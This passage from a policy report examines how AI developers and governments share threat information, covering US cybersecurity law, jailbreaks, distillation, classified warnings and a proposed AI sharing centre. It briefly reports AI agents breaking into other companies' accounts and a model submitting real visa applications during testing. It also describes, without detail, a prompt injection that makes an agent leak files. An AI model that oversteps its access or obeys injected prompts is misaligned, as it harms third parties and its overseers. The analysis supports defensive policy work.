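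The Department of Homeland Security runs the official channel, which accepts information by email, web form or automated feed. The U.S. Code makes exceptions for follow-up messages about an indicator a company has already shared, and for talks between a company and its own federal regulator. If Lab A instead wrote first to a contact at the National Security Agency, it could not count on the liability protection. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, describes the protections for the department's channels as stronger.

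Receiving a warning creates little new risk. Under the Act, companies have no duty to share, and a warning from Lab A does not create a duty for Lab B to act.

### What Congress protected

The protections apply to "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures", and both terms depend on what counts as a "cybersecurity threat". The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) defines a threat as an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of the system or the information in it. Congress excluded actions that the First Amendment protects, and actions that solely violate a consumer term of service or licensing agreement.

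A "cyber threat indicator" is much broader than an address or a file hash. It is information necessary to describe or identify any of the following:

- suspicious probing of a system
- a security vulnerability, or a method of exploiting one or of defeating a security control
- a way of tricking a legitimate user into helping an attacker unwittingly
- unauthorised remote control of a system
- the harm an incident caused, including a description of the stolen information
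- any other attribute of a threat, unless another law forbids disclosing it

ATT&CK techniques therefore qualify. The word "necessary" sets a limit, so Lab A could share the address of the fake sign-in page but would struggle to justify sending the deceived researcher's whole mailbox.

A defensive measure is an action, signature or technique that detects, prevents or mitigates a threat, such as the detection rule that Lab A could send with its indicator. Congress excluded measures that destroy, substantially harm or give unauthorised access to somebody else's system without consent, so the law would not protect Lab A if it broke into the attacker's cloud account to delete the stolen checkpoint.

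Sharing must also meet several conditions, which the U.S. Code sets out:

- The purpose must be to protect systems or information from a threat or vulnerability.
- Before sharing an indicator, a company must review it and remove personal information that isn't directly related to the threat, or use software built to do so.
- Companies must secure the indicators they share or receive.
- A recipient must obey the sender's lawful restrictions on further sharing and use.

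A company must remove personal information only if it knows at the time of sharing that the information is about a specific person. Lab A should therefore not lose its liability protection over a detail it honestly overlooked. The rule on restrictions should give some legal force to the Forum's limits on what members may do with shared information, and perhaps also to an amber label.

### Applying the definitions to four AI events

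The Act has no provisions specific to AI, and courts appear to have rarely interpreted it. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reports that experts told GAO the law's age makes AI-specific threats difficult to report. The difficulty varies considerably across the four events that the common formats also handle unevenly. The answers in the table are interpretations of the Act's text, which a court could reject.

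| Event | Is it a "cybersecurity threat"? | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder copies model weights | Yes | Almost none |
| A prompt defeats a model's safeguards | Yes, if it makes the system leak data or run commands. Doubtful, if the model only writes something it should have refused | Whether a refusal is a "security control" |
| Thousands of accounts harvest a model's outputs | Arguable | Whether harvesting harms confidentiality, and whether it only breaches consumer terms |
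| A developer's agent breaks into another company | Yes | None about the warning, but the break-in itself gets no protection |

Weight theft is the kind of threat Congress had in mind, because it is an unauthorised effort to compromise the confidentiality of stored information. If Lab A's weights are stolen, it may share the address, the receiving account and the method with Lab B. It may also tell Lab B that a checkpoint was stolen, because a description of the stolen information counts as an indicator under the law.

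Whether the Act covers a jailbreak depends on what the safeguard is for. Congress defined a security control as one that protects an information system or its information. If a prompt hidden in a web page makes an AI agent send a user's files to a stranger, the attacker has defeated such a control, and Lab A can share the prompt. But when a model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, the safeguard protects the public, and the system still works normally after a jailbreak extracts the explanation. Lab A's lawyers could argue that safeguards are part of how the system is meant to run, so defeating them harms its integrity. That reading is reasonable but not obvious. Typing a prompt may also count as speech, in which case the First Amendment exclusion could apply.

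The law therefore gives the weakest protection to sharing jailbreaks that help with weapons, which are the ones developers most want to share for public safety. The case for protection is stronger when a jailbreak makes a model write code for a real intrusion, because the threat is then to the victim's systems.

**Distillation.** Developers usually describe harvesting as a violation of their terms, but the Act excludes only actions that "solely" involve a violation of a "consumer" term. AI developers generally have separate terms for businesses that connect to a model through its programming interface, so the exclusion may not cover harvesting done that way. The campaigns that Anthropic described also seem to involve more than a violation of terms, because they used false accounts and resellers. A single subscriber who saves his own chats to train a small model would probably fall within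 the exclusion.

Even if the exclusion does not apply, the harvesting must still meet the main definition. A distiller who asks ordinary questions receives answers that the model gives to any paying customer, so it is hard to say whose confidentiality is harmed. The argument that confidentiality is harmed is stronger where a developer hides a model's written-out reasoning and the distiller finds prompts that expose it, because the developer meant to keep that information private.

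If distillation falls outside the Act, the labs may still compare accounts, since the Act doesn't limit otherwise lawful activity, but they would have to rely on the agencies' 2014 antitrust statement and on general privacy law. Comparing accounts can mean sharing personal details. If a lab gave a rival the details of a reseller's innocent customer, that customer might have a claim that the Act's liability shield does not clearly block.

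Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies share threat intelligence, takes a similar view. He said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that he could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what AI requires, but that the Act would "absolutely" benefit from definitions that include distillation attacks.

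The Act's definition of a threat does not require a human attacker or any intent, so the July attack on Hugging Face fits it. Under the Act, Hugging Face could have shared its indicators with every AI developer, and OpenAI could have warned the owners of the other accounts its agents entered. Any of those owners could still have sued OpenAI over the intrusion.

A developer in this position has more to fear from telling the government. Agencies may not use what they receive under the Act to regulate a company's lawful activities, except to inform new cybersecurity rules. They may, however, use it to investigate and prosecute listed crimes, including espionage, theft of trade secrets and offences under section 1030 of the federal criminal code, the computer crime law that Schneier raised in OpenAI's case. This helps most victims, who want the intruder caught. But a lab whose own agent was the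 intruder would be giving the government evidence about itself, though it can warn the victim directly without telling the government.

### The antitrust exemption and customer lists

The Act also lets private companies exchange indicators, defensive measures and help investigating a threat without violating antitrust law. This protection is firmer than the agencies' 2014 statement. The U.S. Code's definition of antitrust law covers the main federal antitrust statutes, the ban on unfair methods of competition that the FTC enforces, and state antitrust laws consistent with them. The exemption therefore also applies to antitrust suits by private plaintiffs and state attorneys general.

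The Act does not permit price-fixing, dividing up markets, monopolising, boycotts, or exchanges of prices, costs, customer lists or plans for future competition. The bar on customer lists is better read as covering lists that help companies divide or poach business. A list of suspected distillers' fraudulent accounts, which every lab wants to close, does neither. But it is still literally a list of customers, so Lab A would be wise to send the signs that identify an account as suspicious and leave out the account's spending.

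It is also unsettled whether a company can be sued for sharing that breaches a contract. The Act does not change any contract or terms of service, but its liability shield bars any lawsuit over protected sharing. If Lab A promised a business customer never to disclose the customer's data, then shared an indicator drawn from it, the customer would cite the first provision and Lab A the second. Lab A can avoid the problem by writing an exception for security warnings into its contracts.

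### Two lapses and a deadline

Congress set the Act to expire after ten years, on 30 September 2025. Its protections lapsed on 1 October, and the bill that ended a government shutdown restored them on 12 November. They lapsed again from 31 January to 3 February 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times, which cites CISA's guidance. The February renewal applied retroactively from 30 September 2025, according to Wiley Rein, so it covered companies that had shared information during the gaps, but a lawyer advising a company in October 2025 could not have counted on that.

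The February renewal ran to 30 September 2026. Congress then extended the law to 11 December in a stopgap funding bill, which the House passed by 370 votes to 48 (Edwards, 2026, *House OKs Stopgap Bill to Fund Government Through Dec. 11*).

Sharing does not become illegal when the Act lapses. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, explained that the protections stop for new exchanges but continue for information that companies shared earlier. Even so, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires* (2025) advised companies to check immediately whether they could go on sharing. For an AI developer, a lapse matters more for exchanges about weight theft, which had solid protection, than for exchanges about distillation, where protection was already doubtful.

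### Did companies share less?

The evidence that sharing fell is thin. The Record's *Extension of CISA 2015 info-sharing protections passes* reports that the first lapse left federal officials unaware of the full scope of threats to critical infrastructure, but gives no figures. In a letter of 1 November 2026, 35 business associations argued that the speed of sharing depends on the legal certainty the Act provides. They were lobbying for renewal and had reason to stress the danger.

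Daniel also wants the Act renewed, so his account is more telling where it weakens the case for renewal. He told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, though he thought the uncertainty had possibly discouraged new organisations from starting or existing ones from expanding. He also said that CISA was sending fewer alerts, which he put down to cuts in staff and money. If companies did receive less information after September 2025, the Act's lapse would be only one possible cause.

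The actions of AI developers and carriers in 2026 fit Daniel's description. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were comparing distillers' accounts by April, and eight carriers founded C2 ISAC in May, four months before the Act was due to expire. Established groups have contracts and habits that survive a lapse, but a small AI company deciding whether to join its first exchange has neither, and its lawyer may well advise it to wait. According to Bureaucracy Times, the experts GAO consulted for its November 2026 report named uncertainty about liability as a key reason for reluctance to share information about AI tools. This is opinion, not measurement, but it concerns the companies most likely to hesitate.

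The government's plans also depend on the Act. In July 2026, industry groups told House leaders that Gold Eagle, a Treasury Department clearinghouse meant to find and patch vulnerabilities quickly, would be "fundamentally at risk" without the Act, according to Federal News Network.

### The fight over a long renewal

The annual defence bill that the House passed on 22 July 2026, by 216 votes to 212, includes a ten-year renewal of the Act, through 2035, in Section 1706. The section would also define AI and critical infrastructure, update the government's procedures for sharing, and address the use of AI for cybersecurity purposes, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. MeriTalk's summary does not mention a change to the definition of "cybersecurity threat", which leaves it unclear whether the Act covers jailbreaks and distillation. Daniel would prefer a medium-term renewal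 of the present text, followed by a careful update for AI.

The main opponent in the Senate is Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs its Homeland Security Committee. He told Roll Call that he would support a long renewal if it included his amendment making it illegal for officials to pressure social media companies into restricting speech. The Record describes his demand as a ban on work by the agency CISA against online disinformation. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused him of confusing the agency with the law that shares its initials. Peters has sponsored two bills to extend the Act through fiscal year 2035, one of which makes no other change.

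The defence bill stalled for other reasons. Senate Democrats blocked debate on their chamber's version on 14 July over military action against Iran and the size of the budget. That version had no matching renewal. In December, some lawmakers feared that the bill might fail for the first time in decades, according to Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026), and negotiators were considering attaching it to the next stopgap funding bill. Even if the defence bill passed, the final version might still leave out a renewal, as the previous year's did.

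With a week to go, the outcome was undecided. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reported that the White House had asked for a stopgap lasting until 31 March 2027. On 4 December, The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* reported that negotiators were discussing a similar date. The September stopgap extended the Act, and a new one may well do the same.

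A long renewal is more likely to pass after January, when Democrats take control of both chambers and Paul loses his chairmanship. Peters is retiring, but Maggie Hassan, the committee's next most senior Democrat, co-sponsored his original ten-year bill. Paul could still object as an individual senator.

### Duties to report to governments

The Act makes sharing optional. Other laws oblige AI developers to report certain incidents, and the reports go to governments.

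| Rule | What a developer must report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Weight theft or loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a body such as the police in the urgent cases |
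| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours after the developer determines that one has occurred | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches and the copying of weights | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. 5 days for weights | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

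The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it. But the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, so Meta must still report them, though it is not bound by the code's detailed deadlines.

The theft at Lab A shows how much these rules differ. Lab A discovered it on 23 October, so the EU code would require a first report by 28 October if the checkpoint belonged to a covered model. California would not require a report, because nobody died or was injured. Anthropic's proposals for AI legislation are stricter and count the theft itself as an incident.

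CISA has drafted a rule that would require companies in critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents. The agency missed the statutory deadline of October 2025, and the White House had been reviewing the rule since 1 October 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times. The final text will determine whether AI developers have to comply.

Compulsory reports don't get the protections that the 2015 Act gives voluntary sharing. A regulator can act on a report that a developer files under SB 53, because the report is meant to help enforce the law. The Act also leaves in place any duty to give information to the federal government. It supersedes state rules that restrict or expressly regulate authorised sharing, but a developer's argument that this overrides California's reporting duty looks weak, because that duty arises from the incident, whether or not the developer has told anyone else.

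Rival developers do not normally see any of these reports. California exempts them from its public-records law and lets the Office of Emergency Services pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, a list that does not include other AI companies. From January 2027, the office must publish an anonymised, aggregated summary each year. New York's new office will also publish annual reports, and the EU authorities have to protect confidential information and trade secrets. Lab B might learn from a yearly summary that weight theft is becoming more common, but the summary wouldn't contain the attacker's address, and the indicator that Lab A wrote in October would have expired before California published its first summary.

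## Classified intelligence about attacks on AI developers

Governments can also learn about attacks on AI developers without a report from the victim, because intelligence agencies watch the attackers and may discover an operation before the target notices it. The agencies often keep this knowledge secret, even from the target.

### Why an agency may know first

A company can detect an attack only once the attacker reaches its systems or staff. By then the attacker has chosen a target, rented servers, registered domain names and perhaps created fake job applicants. In ATT&CK, this preparation falls under the Resource Development tactic, and most of it leaves no trace in the victim's logs. An intelligence agency can learn of it weeks earlier if it reads the attackers' messages, has access to their servers or has an informant among them. A contributor to *The National Security Memorandum on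 Artificial Intelligence*, a set of reactions from Georgetown University's policy institute CSET, writes that technology companies know a great deal about AI but the US government knows more about dealing with foreign threats.

Warning a company about an attack can expose an intelligence agency's source. If a hacking group mentions a new server in only one private message, and the target blocks that server before anyone has used it, the group will suspect that somebody is reading its messages and move to another channel. The agency then loses whatever else it would have learned there, possibly including the next warning for the same company. If an ally's intelligence service supplied the information, the ally must also agree to release it. Officials can face prosecution for sharing classified information with someone who lacks a clearance, so they tend to stay silent in doubtful cases.

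Nobody outside the agencies can say how often they learn of an attack before the targeted company does. In the best-documented cases, such as GTG-1002 and the distillation campaigns, the companies found the evidence themselves. But a secret warning that stopped an attack would rarely become public, so the known cases probably understate what the agencies see.

### Ways to pass on a secret

An agency can speak most freely to company staff who hold security clearances. Gekker and colleagues describe the US process, in which investigators examine a person's finances, foreign contacts and travel, drug use, employment and social media, and sometimes require a polygraph test. The government separately approves the company to handle classified material through a facility clearance, and the company needs a trained officer to keep up with the rules. A cleared security chief can then attend regular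 briefings, as telecommunications carriers did every two weeks. Even with a clearance, a person can receive a particular secret only if the agency decides they need to know it.

When there is no time for a background investigation, officials can grant someone access to classified information for a single briefing. In 2013 the FBI said it had given temporary clearances to scores of bank executives so it could tell them who was attacking their websites. This is much faster than granting a full clearance, but people briefed this way usually leave without documents and cannot ask follow-up questions later.

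An analyst can also write an unclassified summary below the classified text. Officials call the boundary a tear line, because the recipient gets only what is below it. Anyone at the company can read the summary, forward it as its handling label allows and load its contents into ordinary software.

Finally, agencies can publish an unclassified advisory, which reaches every developer, including foreign ones, and the attackers. The NSA, the FBI and CISA published one on 8 September 2026, naming the six Chinese companies they accused of distillation. ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* reports that the agencies mapped the companies' behaviour to ATLAS, from initial access to exfiltration, and described signs of distillation, such as an account whose use is out of proportion to its subscription. They also described "transfer stations", resellers through which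 the companies got around geographic restrictions.

The advisory kept the attackers' names and some indication of the agencies' confidence, in their assessment that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns. But it came more than six months after Anthropic publicly accused three of the six companies. Attackers can also use a public advisory to prepare. According to MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models*, the agencies advised developers to subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers, and a distiller who reads this can start checking for altered answers.

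Agencies can also let a company benefit from secret intelligence without disclosing it. Gekker and colleagues suggest background checks that look for ties to foreign intelligence services but do not lead to a clearance. The lab might learn only that an applicant is a risk, which protects the source but leaves the applicant no evidence to dispute. Agencies can attack a lab's systems with its permission, using methods they know foreign services use. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, recommend that intelligence community teams test AI infrastructure this way. The lab learns which of its defences fail, but not who was planning to exploit them.

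### From an intercept to an indicator

In a fictitious example, the NSA intercepts a message on 5 October 2026 from an officer in a state hacking group that the agency has tracked for years. The officer tells a colleague that the server at 198.51.100.23 is ready. It hosts a copy of Lab B's sign-in page, and the group plans to email Lab B's researchers links to the page that month to reach the company's model weights.

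The NSA's analysts write a classified report. Four days later, the agency releases a STIX indicator to AI developers.

| Part of the intelligence | Classified report | STIX indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Address | 198.51.100.23 | The same address, as a pattern |
| Dates | Server ready on 5 October, attack planned for that month | Valid from 9 October to 8 November |
| Technique | Emailed links to a fake sign-in page | Spearphishing Link, T1566.002 |
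| Source | An intercepted message from a known officer | Missing |
| Attacker | The named state group | Missing |
| Confidence | High that the group controls the server, moderate that it will attack that month | Missing |
| Target | Lab B | Missing |
| Intent | To copy model weights | Missing |

The analysts replaced 5 October with the release date because the original date could help the group identify the message. They could include the technique only because the fake page was already on the open internet, where a security company might have found it. If the server had still been empty, a warning about phishing would have shown the group that somebody knew its plans.

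STIX has a confidence score from 0 to 100, objects for attackers and victims, and a field for a campaign's objective, but the NSA left this information out to protect its source.

If Lab B blocks every address it receives, the missing details hardly matter. Otherwise an analyst has to notice this one in the government's AIS feed, which carried thousands of records a day in 2024, and nothing in the record shows that it concerns Lab B more than a hospital or a bank.

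Knowing the group's target and intent would also have stayed useful after the group moved to another server. If Lab B had known that the group wanted its weights, it could have warned the researchers with access to them, required hardware security keys for their accounts and watched the storage closely for months.

The agency could instead release a tear line such as "A state-backed group plans to phish employees of US AI developers this month to steal model weights." This gives the intent without singling out Lab B, but it omits the address, so software cannot search for it. Releasing both the address and the intent would help Lab B most, but it would also be most likely to reveal that someone had read the message.

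### What the US government offered in 2026

The 2015 Act requires federal agencies to have procedures for sharing classified indicators with cleared company representatives and for declassifying indicators so that others can use them. The renewal in the House defence bill would require the government to maintain the ability to share indicators in real time, "consistent with protections for classified information", according to MeriTalk. Agencies could therefore still withhold secrets they considered too sensitive.

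The NSA shares intelligence with companies through its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, mostly at the unclassified level and mainly with defence contractors. In 2023 it added an AI Security Center there. The Defense Department, now also called the War Department, runs a separate voluntary program for exchanging threat information with contractors, and in 2024 it opened the program to those without a facility clearance. An AI developer with the right defence contract could benefit from these programs, but developers without one need warnings too.

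President Biden's October 2024 National Security Memorandum on AI treated AI developers as likely targets. His national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said it made adversary threats to the AI sector "a top-tier intelligence priority", according to ASIS International's *How the Biden Administration Memo Affects Private Sector*. A law firm's summary, Mondaq's *The Biden Administration Issues National Security Memorandum on AI*, states that agencies were to give developers timely cybersecurity and counterintelligence information.

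The published text is weaker than that summary. In the copy held by AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, the *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024) has a section on foreign intelligence threats that sets a policy of giving private organisations "appropriate" help "as necessary", but contains no explicit order to warn them. The memorandum gave intelligence officials 90 days to review their collection priorities and 180 days to list the most likely ways foreign actors could compromise the AI supply chain. A classified annex may have contained more. The 90-day deadline fell on 22 January 2025, two days after President Trump took office, so a new administration inherited nearly all the work.

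Trump rescinded the memorandum on 5 June 2026 through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). His administration objected to the earlier memorandum's "ideological mandates", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), which did not single out the provisions on espionage. The new memorandum still addresses threats to developers but gives different instructions.

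| | October 2024 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence collection | Review priorities so as to identify foreign threats to the US AI industry better | Prioritise foreign AI technologies, uses and policies that threaten the US |
| Help for developers | Appropriate assistance as necessary, and unclassified guidance on known threats | Partnerships with willing companies, which may include threat intelligence, help with vetting staff, joint red-team exercises and technical support like that for defence contractors |
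| Agencies responsible for that help | Not specified for assistance. Defense, CISA, the FBI and the NSA for guidance | War, Energy, the Director of National Intelligence, and the NSA through its AI Security Center |

The 2026 version is more useful to a developer because it names threat intelligence and extends to AI companies the kind of help that defence contractors already receive. But the phrase "may include" lets the agencies decide what each partnership covers. The White House gave them 120 days, until 3 October, to develop the partnerships but did not require them to announce any, so outsiders may not find out whether they met the deadline. The NSA has also said little about its role in the government's voluntary program for testing models, and its deputy director did not say which companies take part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

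A developer's access could also depend on its relations with the administration. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), agency heads must end agreements with companies whose "pattern of conduct" conflicts with the administration's policy. They can make exceptions for purposes including threat intelligence sharing, but each lasts at most a year.

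CISA, which specialises in unclassified warnings, is not among the agencies the White House told to form the partnerships. It was also missing from the White House's AI task force in October 2026, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). It co-wrote the September advisory, so it still has some part in warning developers.

The most specific promise to developers concerns distillation. In a memo of 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, committed the administration to telling US AI companies about foreign attempts at large-scale distillation, "including the tactics employed and actors involved" (quoted in Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*). The memo did not name any company engaged in distillation, according to Defense One (2026). The September advisory, issued four and a half months later, named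 six companies and described their tactics, so the administration kept at least the public part of the promise. The agencies may have told the labs more in private in the meantime.

Just Security also describes a bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced in April. It would require the government to identify the companies behind distillation attacks, publish a list of them and consider trade restrictions. Officials often base such restrictions on classified evidence that they never release. The list would therefore be another way for the government to share its conclusions without the evidence behind them, and a lab could close a listed company's accounts on that basis.

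### Is classification the main obstacle?

Gekker and colleagues write that AI labs face state attackers but have limited access to classified threat intelligence. They estimate that a lab would need at least five years and the government's active support to defend against the best-resourced states, partly because only the government can provide counterintelligence at the necessary scale. For example, if a foreign intelligence service is recruiting one of a lab's engineers, the lab may see nothing unusual in its logs until the engineer copies something, while a government agency watching that service could know months earlier.

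Giving more staff security clearances would only partly solve this problem. If Lab B's security chief heard about the intercepted message in a classified briefing, she couldn't repeat it to the uncleared engineers who run the email filters, or type the classified address into Lab B's ordinary log search, which isn't approved for secrets. She could ask the engineers to block the address without giving a reason, but only if the agency allowed it. In practice, the agency would still have to write a releasable version before most of the company could act. Her clearance would help mainly because she would know that this address, out of thousands, deserved immediate attention.

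Nationality limits the benefits further. US clearances normally go only to citizens, and according to the 2024 memorandum, the US AI industry depends in substantial part on scientists and engineers who moved to the country. A lab can receive briefings with only two or three cleared people, but some of the people best placed to act on a warning may be ineligible to hear it. Cohere and other developers outside the US would usually have to rely on their own governments, which may need American permission to pass on American intelligence. Agencies can avoid both problems by issuing a tear line or a public advisory.

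Information also fails to flow from developers to the government, for reasons that have little to do with classification. An agency may intercept a message about "the new accounts" and be unable to understand it without a developer's records. In distillation cases, most of the evidence is in the developers' account data, which they have been comparing with one another through the Frontier Model Forum. The House bill would create a voluntary, confidential channel through which model owners could send information to the government. Just Security presumes that the government would share information in return, but the provision covers only what companies send. A developer may hesitate to use such a channel for the same reasons the carriers kept agencies out of their new center.

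How much classification matters therefore depends on the threat. For distillation, jailbreaks and a developer's own misbehaving agents, the companies hold most of the evidence, and declassifying more intelligence would change little. Classification is probably the largest obstacle when a state is preparing to steal weights or place an insider, because the target may have no evidence of its own until after the harm has occurred. Most public cases involve threats that companies can detect themselves, partly because companies can publish what they find and intelligence agencies usually can't.

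## The proposed AI information sharing and analysis center

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 recommends an AI information sharing and analysis center, or AI-ISAC, through which agencies and AI developers could each share information that the other lacks. By early December 2026, there was no public sign that the center had opened. Government and industry had meanwhile started or proposed several other bodies that would do parts of its work.

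### What the Action Plan recommends

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would set up and lead the center, in partnership with the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's office for testing AI models. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the center is meant to promote sharing of "AI-security threat information and intelligence across U.S. critical infrastructure sectors".

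The plan, which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces, consists mostly of "recommended policy actions" listed with the responsible agencies. The AI-ISAC recommendation has no deadline or budget and does not list who could join.

The phrase "AI-security threat information" could cover several kinds of warning. A hospital might need to know that a diagnostic model it downloaded contains malicious code. A bank might want to know that criminals are using AI to write phishing emails, and an AI developer would want the address from which somebody is stealing model weights. The phrase "across critical infrastructure sectors" suggests that the center would serve organizations like the hospital and the bank, since AI is not one of the government's critical infrastructure sectors. Cybersecurity Dive nevertheless expected the center to help AI companies exchange threat information and brief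 the government on what they found. It would be the first such center for a technology instead of an industry.

The Clinton administration let companies design the sector centers, but DHS would lead the AI center. AI developers may be as wary of a center inside the government as the carriers that founded C2 ISAC were.

### From a playbook to an undecided memo

In January 2025, before Trump took office, CISA published its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*. It followed two exercises in 2024 in which officials and companies rehearsed responses to an attack on an AI system. The playbook is for partners in the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, CISA's voluntary program for working with companies. It gives them checklists of what to report about attacks on AI and explains what CISA may do with a report, including warning others.

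A company could use the playbook without joining a new organisation. But each report went to CISA, whose staff decided what to pass on, so developers could not share information directly with each other as members of a sector center can.

On 3 February 2026, Nick Andersen, then CISA's executive assistant director for cybersecurity, told reporters that the plan for the AI-ISAC was "a pre-decisional memo right now", meaning officials had not yet decided on it, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. He said the agencies were considering a couple of options and that he knew of no launch date.

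Andersen gave two reasons for taking time. He said that if the government designed the center badly, the industry might later create "a separate, parallel group". He also didn't want the center to duplicate what companies already had. By then, the Frontier Model Forum's members had a parallel group, having signed their sharing agreement eleven months earlier. A separate private group had also launched in October 2025 under the name AI-ISAC, the same name as the government's proposal.

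The government also had to rebuild the legal basis for confidential meetings. A 1972 law generally requires groups that advise federal agencies to meet in public and publish their records. DHS had exempted the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), created in 2006, so that companies could discuss their weaknesses with officials in private. When DHS ended that arrangement in 2025, some meetings stopped.

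CISA was still developing the replacement, ANCHOR-CI, when Cybersecurity Dive reported on it in February 2026. Andersen said that CIPAC had no explicit focus on cybersecurity. The new framework would let CISA convene groups on particular topics and include infrastructure operators that had no clear place before. That would suit AI developers, which don't have a sector of their own. However, ANCHOR-CI would not replace a sharing center, because it provides a setting for meetings but no analysts or feed of indicators.

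### Gold Eagle, which the government built first

In July 2026 the government started Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that AI models discover. President Trump had ordered it in Executive Order 14409. The Treasury, CISA and the War Department manage it, and participation is voluntary, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq.

Suppose that Lab A's model finds a flaw in a file-transfer program that thousands of companies use. If Lab A reports it to Gold Eagle, the report goes through these steps:

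1. Gold Eagle takes in the report and validates it, which means checking that the flaw is real.
2. It compares the report with others and merges duplicates. Several labs that run similar models over the same code are likely to find the same flaw.
3. It tells the maker of the program through VINCE, a platform at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute that CISA already used for disclosing flaws. The maker can then prepare a patch before attackers learn of the problem.
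4. It sends validated information and fixes to system operators and federal agencies, starting with the flaws that matter most.

Gold Eagle is also meant to coordinate who scans which software, so that companies duplicate less work. It does not replace the older channels. Someone who finds a flaw without AI should still report it through VINCE, and a company with an intruder in its network should use the existing channels for incidents.

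A large part of the work is deciding what to ignore for now. Andersen, who had become CISA's acting director, called for "ruthless prioritization" at the Black Hat security conference in August, because AI was finding flaws faster than organisations could fix them. The government's indicator feed had a similar problem with volume, but Gold Eagle has an advantage because anyone who has the program can check a vulnerability, whereas an address on its own does not show why it is suspicious.

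Reporting a flaw in someone else's software is also easier for the sender than describing an intrusion into its own network, as OpenAI's prompt notice to JFrog in July suggested. Lab A's report contains no customer data or names of employees who clicked on a bad link. The one obvious recipient is the program's maker, which has a clear task.

A description of an unpatched flaw can help an attacker, and a lab that reports many difficult flaws reveals something about how good its unreleased model is. Companies also want legal protection. Lawyers writing on Mondaq advise participants to check whether the 2015 Act covers what they do and, where it might not, to look for protection in the terms of participation.

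Gold Eagle is of little use for most of the warnings that AI developers want to give each other. Stolen passwords and accounts used to distill a model are not software flaws, and jailbreaks and misbehaving agents also fit badly. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said of agents that use access they should not have, "there's no patch to issue and no vulnerability identifier to publish", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*.

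### The White House task force

On 4 October 2026, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force named after his preferred term for AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson; Emil Michael, the War Department's under secretary for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who became head of the federal personnel office in 2025.

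Geller noted that CISA was missing from the group, but the agency still took part in related work. The day after the first formal meeting, on 15 October, CISA, the NSA and the standards agency NIST published voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, whose office would help set up the AI-ISAC, runs a working group with Clayton on the accord that AI companies signed in September.

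The task force began with an incident at the State Department. Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real visa application form online and submitted 20 incomplete applications, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic reported the episode to the government.

The task force's leaders responded by warning AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", among other things, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Their statement called reporting a national security duty but did not explain how the government would check compliance or punish companies that failed to report, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. Two weeks after the task force's creation, Clayton said that "the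 American people want to know the government is the cop on the beat", and the task force was considering mandatory reports, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

At its first meeting, the task force assigned Michael to build the reporting system. Stan reports that the system should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force also asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks, which will cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The task force did not discuss new laws or rules.

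### An offer of legal relief

By the 12 November meeting, officials had started to offer incentives. They discussed how to get operators of critical infrastructure to describe vulnerabilities and attacks "without fear of legal consequences", according to a Reuters report carried by CNA, *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. An administration official told Bloomberg the task force had urged agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for the next 12 months, and perhaps longer. The official thought regulators' older standards might be out of date and might discourage companies from sharing important information, according to the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News' account of the Bloomberg report, *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*.

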